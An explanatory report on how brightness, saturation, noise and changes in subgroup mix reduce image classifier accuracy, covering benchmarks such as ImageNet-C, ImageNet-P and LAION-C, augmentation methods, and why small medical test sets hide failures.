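# How brightness, saturation, noise and subgroup mix affect image classifiers, and why small medical datasets hide the failures

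## Image changes, subgroup changes and how accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "disease present" or "disease absent" for an X-ray. Many classifiers score well on the pictures their developers set aside for testing but lose accuracy on pictures that are brighter, paler or grainier, or on a different mix of patients. These losses are easy to miss in medical imaging because test collections are often small and come from only a few hospitals.

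A colour picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue light. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network turns the pixel values into a score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. To train the network, developers collect pictures with known labels and compute a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. They then change all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeat this many thousands of times. Because this procedure does not specify which features of a picture to use, the network can learn to use any regularity in the training pictures that lowers the average loss.

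Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on pictures they kept out of training. These usually come from the same source as the training pictures and are called an "i.i.d. test set", short for "independent and identically distributed". Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the accuracy that such a test estimates as $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$, the probability that the classifier $f$ gives picture $x$ its correct label $y$ when both come from $D$, the distribution that supplied the training data. A test score of 92% therefore estimates accuracy on further pictures from $D$. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to admit different patients, its pictures come from a different distribution, and accuracy may no longer be 92%. Distribution shift is any difference between the data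 a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

### Three changes to one pixel

The table shows how changes in brightness, saturation and noise affect a purple pixel of the kind common in stained tissue, with red at 180, green at 100 and blue at 200. Values in brackets are the results before the software forces them into the permitted range.

| Change | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
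| None | 180 | 100 | 200 |
| Brightness: add 60 | 240 | 160 | 255 (260) |
| Brightness: multiply by 1.5 | 255 (270) | 150 | 255 (300) |
| Saturation: factor 0.6 | 162 | 114 | 174 |
| Saturation: factor 0 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Gaussian noise: draws of +25, −12, +9 | 205 | 88 | 209 |

The two common ways to define a brightness change are adding a constant to each channel and multiplying each channel by a factor. Adding a positive constant raises every channel by the same amount, so black turns grey, while multiplying leaves black at zero and changes bright values the most. *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, Huamán's tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, combines the two in one formula that multiplies first and then adds.

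Both versions can push a channel above 255, the largest number the file can hold, and the software then stores 255 instead. This is called clipping, and it destroys information because different inputs end up with the same output. A second pixel with values 180, 100 and 230 also becomes 240, 160 and 255 when 60 is added. Subtracting 60 afterward gives a blue value of 195, which is wrong for both pixels. If two areas of tissue differed only in that channel, no classifier could recover the difference. Without clipping, the addition would have preserved every difference between pixels. Huamán corrects an underexposed photograph with a factor of 1.3 and a constant of 40, and the clouds lose their detail because every value above about 165 becomes 255. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), a study of models that process pictures and text together, uses stronger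 settings, testing brightness factors of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. On a scale that stops at 255, a factor of 2.0 turns every value in the upper half of the range into 255.

Saturation is the strength of colour. To change it, software first computes the pixel's grey value, a weighted average that reflects how bright each primary colour looks. The lecture notes *Adjusting Brightness* give the weights as 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue, so the purple pixel has a grey value of 54 + 59 + 22 = 135. Each channel then moves towards or away from 135:

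$$\text{new value} = 135 + s \times (\text{old value} - 135)$$

A saturation factor $s$ of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, 0.6 makes it paler, 0 makes it grey, and values above 1 make its colour stronger. Haeberli and Voorhies, in *Image Processing By Interpolation and Extrapolation*, showed that one blending rule covers both saturation and multiplicative brightness. The software mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself to change saturation, and with pure black to change brightness. The widely used Python library Pillow applies the same rule, as its *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance* shows. A saturation change with a factor of 0.6 can be reversed, apart from rounding. At a factor of 0, all colours with the same grey value become identical, so information is lost even though no channel reached its limit.

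Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each channel of each pixel. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve's width, or standard deviation, sets the strength of the noise. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a network design under noise, rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds the random numbers, clips the results to that range and converts them back to 8-bit values. The weakest noise it tests has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 on the 255 scale. The strongest has a standard deviation of 1.20, which is larger than the whole range, so most channels end up at or near 0 or 255. Unlike a constant shift in brightness, noise cannot be subtracted afterwards, because the individual random numbers are unknown.

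In real images, brightness varies with daylight and with exposure, the amount of light a camera collects. A longer exposure multiplies the light at every pixel, so multiplication is the closer imitation of the two. It is still imperfect because image files store a curved function of the light, and Haeberli and Voorhies warn that blending is correct only on values proportional to the light. Pillow blends the stored numbers directly, so a brightness factor of 1.5 does not correspond exactly to an exposure 1.5 times as long. Saturation in a microscope image depends on how much dye the laboratory applied to the tissue and on the scanner's colour settings.

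Noise is more visible when a camera sensor receives little light or an X-ray detector receives a low radiation dose, because light and X-rays arrive as separate photons at random moments. *Photon, Poisson Noise* (Hasinoff, 2014) explains that the variance of a photon count equals its expected value, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average has a typical error of 100, or 1%. At 100 photons, the typical error is 10, or 10%. Photon noise is therefore stronger in absolute terms where the picture is brighter. Gaussian noise with the same strength everywhere is a simplification that Hasinoff calls physically unrealistic. It is most realistic in very dim pictures, where electronic noise that does not depend on the signal outweighs the photon noise.

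Changes like these count as corruptions as long as the correct label stays the same. A brightened photo of a cat still shows a cat, but the label is less likely to hold as the corruption gets stronger. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a test collection of everyday photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. They summarised the results in a score called corruption error. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the fifth level because the damage often hides the object, in which case a wrong answer reveals little about the classifier.

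Corruptions also differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that someone computes to fool a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions chosen without reference to the model, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any change $\delta$ below a size limit $b$ can cause, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$. This report covers average-case failure under corruptions such as dim lighting or a low-dose scan, which are unrelated to the model's weak points.

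### The same pictures in a different mix

Accuracy can also fall when no picture looks any different. Suppose the data consist of groups, such as men and women or patients from several hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training data as a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures and labels within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is that group's share of the whole. The data in use are then

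$$P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

with the same groups and new shares $\beta_g$. A corruption alters the pictures inside the groups. A subpopulation shift alters only the shares.

The shares are often very unequal. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train classifiers to recognise blond hair, is 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Medical collections can be even more unequal. In the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, as Yang and colleagues divide it, the smallest group has 506 of 167,093 training images, or 0.3%. Training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to $\alpha_g$, so a network can fail on a group that small with almost no effect on its average loss. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training methods that protect weak groups, notes that average accuracy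 hides the failure for the same reason.

The mix also affects what the network learns about the larger groups. In one task from *MetaShift* (2022), a network classifies photographs of cats and dogs, and outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority during training. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the minority makes up 10% of each. Then 90% of cats are indoors, compared with 50% of all animals. If a blurred animal is equally likely to be either, an indoor background multiplies the probability of "cat" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9. This inference is correct for the training data, but it fails on the benchmark's test set, where the four combinations of animal and setting are equally common and the background carries no information about the animal. Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and distinguish it from two simpler imbalances, in which an attribute (here,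 the setting) or a label is merely rare in training.

Their fourth type is an attribute that is absent from training. Papers differ on whether to call this "subpopulation shift". *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications, uses the term only for groups already present in training and calls the case of new groups "domain generalization". Its example of domain generalization is a tumour classifier applied to tissue slides from a hospital outside its training set. *BREEDS* (2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for new groups too, and tests "dog" classifiers on breeds that were missing from the training data. This report uses the wider meaning, which fits the mixture formula because a new group has $\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g > 0$. The practical difference is still large, because developers can reweight a rare group during training but not a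 missing one.

In hospitals, both kinds of change tend to occur together, because a new site has its own scanner and its own patients. The distinction also depends on how one defines the groups. If each scanner defines a group, then a change in colour or brightness between scanners is also a change in the subgroup mix. The distinction is still useful, because a model that handles one kind of change may still fail on the other. Koh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models withstood image corruptions but lost accuracy on pictures from a different dataset.

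### From a table of counts to the measures

We can define the usual measures of accuracy using an invented test set of 200 patients. The classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means disease is more likely.

| Patients | Score below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.49 | 0.5 or higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, diseased | 1 | 2 | 27 | 30 |
| Group A, healthy | 100 | 25 | 5 | 130 |
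| Group B, diseased | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Group B, healthy | 20 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| All diseased | 2 | 6 | 32 | 40 |
| All healthy | 120 | 32 | 8 | 160 |

The operating threshold is the score at which the classifier starts to report disease. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 32 of the 40 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 152 of the 160 healthy ones, a specificity of 95%. Its accuracy is 184 out of 200, or 92%. Accuracy depends mostly on the healthy patients because they make up 80% of the sample, so a program that cleared everyone would score 80% without finding any disease. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on the two classes. It is 87.5% for the classifier and 50% for the program that clears everyone.

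A lower threshold misses fewer diseased patients but flags more healthy ones. At 0.2, sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity drops to 75%. The AUC (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased patient has a higher score than a random healthy one. The table contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient is in a higher column in 5,584 of these pairs, and both patients are in the same column in 688. Counting each tie as half gives 5,928 out of 6,400, an AUC of 0.93.

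Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, it can hide a failure. If a change of scanner halved every score, the patients would still be ranked in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.93, but with the threshold still at 0.5, the classifier would flag almost nobody.

These totals combine two groups of patients. The classifier is 95% accurate in group A (152 of 160) and 80% accurate in group B (32 of 40). The overall accuracy of 92% is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the test set (0.8 and 0.2). In a clinic with the opposite mix, the same classifier would be 83% accurate. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure for any group, is 80%. As long as the patients within each group stay the same, no mix of A and B can bring overall accuracy below 80%, which is why Yang and colleagues treat performing well under the least favourable mix and performing well on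 the worst group as the same goal.

The value depends on how one defines the groups. Many studies, including those on CelebA, define each group by both an attribute and the label, which gives four groups in the table instead of two. The group with the lowest accuracy is then the diseased patients of group B, at 50%. That figure is based on ten people, so its confidence interval is very wide.

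## Controlled image changes on everyday photographs

Researchers measure how much a corruption lowers accuracy by running a classifier on a set of pictures and then on altered copies of them. The labels and the mix of objects stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the alteration. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million pictures for training and 50,000 "validation" pictures that serve as a test set. With that many test pictures, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends less than half a percentage point on either side, so researchers can detect even small losses.

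### The first tests, 2016 to 2018

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 validation images. They applied blur, Gaussian noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of file compression, each at about ten strengths. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90 on the 0 to 255 scale, average accuracy fell below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise the images easily. Compression had little effect except at very low quality, and reduced contrast also had little effect. All four networks were sensitive to blur and noise, but the two deeper ones lost accuracy more slowly as the noise increased.

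A year later, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial service that labels customers' pictures. They added impulse noise, which sets a random share of the channel values to 0 or 255. They started each picture at 5% noise and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. At 10% noise, for example, the service labeled a teapot "Biology". Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the labels changed at 14.25% noise on average, and at 35% they had changed for every picture.

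The procedure stops at the first failure, so it measures how much noise it takes to change the labels, not accuracy at a fixed noise level. The results also describe the service as it was in April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) noted that the service had since become more robust to altered inputs, though rotating a picture could still change its labels. Hosseini and colleagues' more lasting result is that the service returned mostly the original labels when they smoothed the noisy pictures before sending them. The noisy pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, but the classifier had failed to use it.

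Neither study measured how well people do on the same task. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) did so in a laboratory, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" or "chair". They ran twelve experiments, one for each kind of distortion, nearly all with five or six participants, for a total of 82,880 trials. Three networks classified pictures with the same distortions. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures (a saturation factor of 0). People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast and much better under noise and blur.

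The networks' errors also became concentrated in fewer categories as the distortion grew. One of the three, ResNet-152, labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Average accuracy does not reveal this difference, because a network that always answers "bottle" still gets every bottle right.

### How ImageNet-C works

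These early studies used different distortions at different strengths, so their results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardised both in ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions and five severity levels give 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation picture, or 3.75 million pictures in all. The corruptions fall into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot (photon) and impulse noise
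- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers to train on ordinary pictures and discourage training on the 15 corruptions. Developers may train on other distortions, and they can tune their methods on four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply, one for each family. Saturation is one of these four, so unlike brightness and noise, it does not count towards the headline score.

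The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. It uses the following settings for full-size pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Saturation: factor, then amount added | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5, +0.1 | 20, +0.2 |
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
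| Shot noise: average count at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise: share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |

To change brightness or saturation, the code first converts red, green and blue into three numbers called hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the three channels divided by 255. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest. The purple pixel from the previous section, with red at 180, green at 100 and blue at 200, has a value of 200/255 = 0.78 and a saturation of 100/200 = 0.5.

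Level 1 brightness raises the value from 0.78 to 0.88. Hue and saturation stay fixed, so all three channels grow by a factor of about 1.13, to roughly 203, 113 and 226. At level 3 the value would be 1.08, so the code clips it to 1 and the pixel becomes 230, 128 and 255. Levels 4 and 5 give the same result. A black pixel, however, keeps getting brighter and reaches mid-grey at level 5, so the effect of a given level depends on how bright the original photograph was. None of the five levels makes a picture darker, so a good brightness score is not evidence that a classifier handles underexposed pictures well.

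Saturation levels 1 and 2 remove most of the colour and levels 3 to 5 strengthen it, so the five levels do not form a single scale. The purple pixel becomes 194, 170 and 200 at level 1, and 160, 0 and 200 at level 3. An average over all five levels therefore mixes losses from pale pictures with losses from oversaturated ones.

The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rises from about 20 on the 255 scale at level 1 to about 97 at level 5. Dodge and Karam saw accuracy fall below 20% at a noise strength between levels 4 and 5. For shot noise, the table gives the average number of photons that a fully lit channel receives. The typical error in a photon count is the square root of the count, so at full brightness the error is 13% of the signal at level 1 and 58% at level 5.

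### From corruption errors to error rates

Fog often hides an object and brightening rarely does, so an error rate of 50% would be a good result on one and a poor result on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

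$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Researchers usually report this as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption, and lower scores are better. The main score is the mean corruption error (mCE), the average over the 15 corruptions.

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has a corruption error of 57 for brightness and 80 for Gaussian noise. To convert these scores back to error rates, we multiply them by AlexNet's error rate for each corruption, averaged over the five levels. For brightness, this gives 0.57 × 56.5% = 32%. The last column below shows the results for several corruptions.

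| Pictures | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5% | – | 23.9% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |

ResNet-50 classifies 76% of clean images correctly, but only 68% after brightening and 29% after Gaussian noise. Of the 15 corruptions, brightness does the least damage, while the three kinds of noise and frosted-glass blur do the most. ResNet-50's error rate averages about 61% across the 15 corruptions, though its mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 is easy to misread as that average.

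A low corruption error can simply mean that a classifier was more accurate to begin with. To separate accuracy from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's error on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47 points and AlexNet's by 45, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 104. Its average score over all 15 corruptions is 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50 does better on corrupted pictures mostly because it does better on all pictures.

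This conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean pictures right, so it has less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet keeps only a fifth of its clean accuracy, falling to 11.4%, while ResNet-50 keeps nearly two fifths. ResNet-50 is therefore more robust relative to clean accuracy. For brightness, ResNet-50 is more robust by both measures, and its error rises by 8 points compared with AlexNet's 13.

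Differences between designs of similar accuracy are harder to explain. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4. Larger networks also did better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1. Small gaps in mCE deserve some caution, because copies of one network that differ only in the random start of their training can also perform differently on corrupted pictures.

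All these figures are averages over five severity levels, and few cameras produce pictures as bad as level 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not list the errors for each level, but if errors rise with severity, ResNet-50's error at the mildest brightness level lies between its clean error of 24% and the average of 32%, so mild brightening adds at most 8 points. For Gaussian noise, the same reasoning gives a range of 24% to 71%, which is too wide to be of much use in estimating the effect of mild noise.

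For saturation, the paper reports only AlexNet's error, which is 65.8%, or 22 percentage points above its error on clean images. This is a larger increase than for brightness. Much of it may come from the strongly oversaturated images, since the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested did about as well as people on images with no colour.

### Predictions that flip between similar frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to study very small changes. Each validation picture becomes a short film of more than 30 frames in which it gradually brightens, tilts, slides sideways or changes in some other way. There are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted label differs between one frame and the next:

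$$FP^f = P\big(f(x_j) \neq f(x_{j-1})\big)$$

Noise has no natural order in time, so each noise frame is a separate, slightly noisy copy of the picture, and the classifier's label for it is compared with its label for the clean picture. As with corruption error, the published scores are relative to AlexNet, here as percentages of AlexNet's flip probability. ResNet-50 scores 62 for brightness, where AlexNet's flip probability is 4.89%, and 59 for Gaussian noise, where it is 23.65%. ResNet-50 therefore changes its label in about 3% of the steps in a brightening film and for about 14% of the slightly noisy copies.

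At a rate of 3%, a film of 30 steps has almost one change of label on average. The changes need not be spread evenly. If a picture's two highest scores are nearly equal, its label may flip many times, while a clear picture's label may never change. A flip is not necessarily a new error, because the label can change from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. The flip probability measures only stability, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would have a perfect score.

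ImageNet-P provides some of the evidence on mild changes that the averages in ImageNet-C lack. Noise too faint to matter to a person changes about one prediction in seven. This has to do with the fine detail that networks learn to rely on. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that predictions were unstable under changes that don't affect colour. When a picture slowly changed in size, the smaller network ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of steps.

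### Training on altered pictures

Developers can reduce these losses by cleaning up a picture before it reaches the classifier or by changing how the classifier learns.

Filtering out noise worked for Hosseini and colleagues, who knew which noise they had added and chose a filter to match. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a general noise-removal method on all of ImageNet-C, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The method also blurred pictures that had no noise, which cancelled the benefit on noisy ones. A method that evens out local contrast lowered the mCE slightly, from 76.7 to 74.5, after the network had trained for a while on pictures processed in the same way.

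The other approach is data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training pictures with the original labels. It works very well when the alterations in training and testing match. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted pictures, and these networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the benefit often did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level (1 in 16, or about 6%) on uniform noise.

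Later methods used varied edits instead of one particular distortion. AugMix, from 2020, sends each training picture through several short random chains of simple edits, such as rotations, and blends the results with the original. DeepAugment runs pictures through an image-processing network after randomly changing that network's parameters. The ImageNet-C leaderboard, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces from the benchmark's code page, lists an mCE of 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with both methods together. That corresponds to an average error of roughly 42% on corrupted pictures, compared with about 61% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so augmentation removed nearly a third of the errors. The error on clean pictures stayed almost the same, at 24.2%.

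Researchers dispute whether this is general robustness or preparation for one particular test. Adding noise in training, for example, resembles several of the 15 corruptions, though not fog. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) credit Mintun, Kirillov and Xie with showing in 2021 that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they were similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. If so, a developer could follow the rule against training on the tested corruptions and still gain mostly from training on near-copies of them.

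*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise carried over surprisingly well to corruptions the network had not seen. However, Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so part of any gain on the benchmark comes from a corruption the network trained on. When Hendrycks and Dietterich trained ResNet-50 to give the same answer with and without uniform noise, its mCE got worse at every setting they tried. The kind of noise and how it is used in training evidently matter a great deal.

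More recent results show how uneven the benefits can be. *MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) tested PixMix, which repeatedly blends training pictures with complex patterns, using five collections of patterns. The test set was CIFAR-100-C, which applies the 15 corruptions to very small photographs in 100 categories. The average error was 50.0% without PixMix and between 30.3% and 35.0% with it, depending on the collection. The errors for brightness and Gaussian noise were as follows.

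| Patterns blended into the training pictures | Brightness error | Gaussian noise error |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal art by human designers | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| Patterns that strongly activate trained networks | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Fractals generated by formula | 21.5% | 52.0% |
| Wavy outlines generated by formula | 22.8% | 45.7% |
| Interference fringes generated by formula | 23.4% | 38.6% |

The choice of patterns changes the error by 2 points for brightness and 21 points for noise, and the collection that is best for brightness is the worst for noise. One would expect this if each augmentation protects mainly against corruptions that resemble it, although Matsuo and colleagues did not measure resemblance. The error rates are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C, partly because the corruptions are weaker. YAMLE's code uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.10 for pictures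 this small and 0.08 to 0.38 for full-size ones.

In the same experiments, the interference fringes helped more against corruptions than against adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to fool the network. On CIFAR-10-C, a version with ten categories, the fringes lowered the error on corrupted pictures from 26.4% to 9.4%. The error on adversarial pictures fell only from 91.3% to 84.2%.

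The dispute matters little to a developer who knows that a camera produces grainy pictures at night. The developer can train on grainy pictures, and the network only needs to handle that kind of grain. The objection is much more serious when a good ImageNet-C score is used as evidence that a classifier can cope with changes nobody anticipated.

### LAION-C and models trained on web pictures

The same objection now applies to models whose developers never set out to train on corruptions. Many recent models learn from collections of hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures from the internet. Li and colleagues searched one of these collections, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They also compared whole collections using FID, which measures the distance between the features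 that a trained network extracts from each collection. A larger FID means less similarity. The FID between ImageNet-C and the LAION pictures was about 40.

Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. On a simplified version with 16 categories, the stronger models all score about the same, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between them. One plausible reason is that the models saw corrupted pictures during training. The search found such pictures in the collection, but it did not measure how common they are or how much the models learned from them. Recent models are also larger and use different designs, which could raise their scores too.

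Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C from six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
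- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels. With 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, the benchmark contains 131,040 pictures. Its distance from the LAION pictures is about 70.

The table gives accuracies on LAION-C, averaged over the five levels. The first column is accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is harder than choosing among LAION-C's 16, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure the loss from distortion.

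| Classifier | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C overall | Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 89.8% | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Vision Transformer (large) | 88.3% | 57.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% |
| ConvNeXt (base) | 87.6% | 42.3% | 44.4% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
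| Best person | – | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% |

The Vision Transformer and the ConvNeXt model are less than one point apart on clean pictures and more than 15 points apart on LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank roughly one pair in six in opposite order (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.66). EVA, which has the highest overall score, was trained on about 30 million pictures before its final training on ImageNet. That is far fewer than LAION contains, so the size of the training collection alone does not explain the ranking.

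Luminance Checkerboard is the distortion closest to an ordinary change in brightness, and it produces the widest gap between old and new models. ResNet-50 got 23% right and the large Vision Transformer 99%. A bigger Vision Transformer, trained on two billion LAION pictures, scored 99.7% at severity level 1, 90.7% at level 4 and 56.6% at level 5, where some cells change by up to 255, the whole brightness range. On Mosaic, the same model fell from 89.0% at level 1 to 14.7% at level 5.

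Low scores could also mean that a distortion had left nothing for any classifier to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues trained this bigger Vision Transformer further on more than 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, so most of the information was still there. This matches the 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that a network can learn almost any distortion it sees in training but performs poorly on those it has not seen.

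### People and current models compared

In the 2018 experiments, people were clearly better than networks under most distortions. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 19 participants and 11,400 trials. Participants could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in 2018, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The best models still matched the best people on Glitched and Vertical Lines, came within a few points of them on Mosaic, and were far ahead on the other three distortions.

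The overall "best person" figure in the table combines the best scores of different people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 pictures for each. About six people saw each distortion, and a score from 300 pictures has a margin of error of around 5 points. On Glitched, the best person scored 78.7% and the best model 78.2%, which is too close to tell which is better. On Geometric Shapes, the best person scored 40.4% and the best model 81.0%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

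The models do not seem to classify pictures the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how closely the failures of models and people match, where 1 means identical failures and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. No model scored above about 0.45. On Stickers, where the patches hide 92% of the object at the strongest level, the best model scored 53.4% and the best person 35.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise the visible parts of the background. If so, part of this apparent robustness to corruption comes from cues that fail when the mix of objects and settings changes.

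Li and colleagues tested the 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept pictures and text, so the scores do not describe the systems that have since replaced them. Each model was given 48,000 of the distorted pictures and had to answer with one of the 16 category names. Both did better than the average person and worse than EVA, which had the advantage of further training on ImageNet, the source of the test pictures. When asked for explanations, the models often described features that were not there, such as a primate's face in a mosaic made from a photograph of a fish. On Stickers, their wrong answers typically named something in the small patches instead of the object underneath.

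## Why small pixel changes alter a prediction

Gaussian noise lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C far more than brightening does. Part of the reason is visible in the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

### Brightness, noise and colour in a linear classifier

Let $x$ be a picture written as a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each channel of each pixel, and let $w$ be a list of $n$ weights. A linear classifier computes the score

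$$w\cdot x + c = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, and reports disease if the score is above zero. The margin is the distance between the score and zero.

Adding the same amount $b$ to every value changes the score by

$$w_1b + w_2b + \dots + w_nb = b\sum_i w_i$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. Positive and negative weights cancel, and a classifier whose weights add up to zero does not react to uniform brightening at all.

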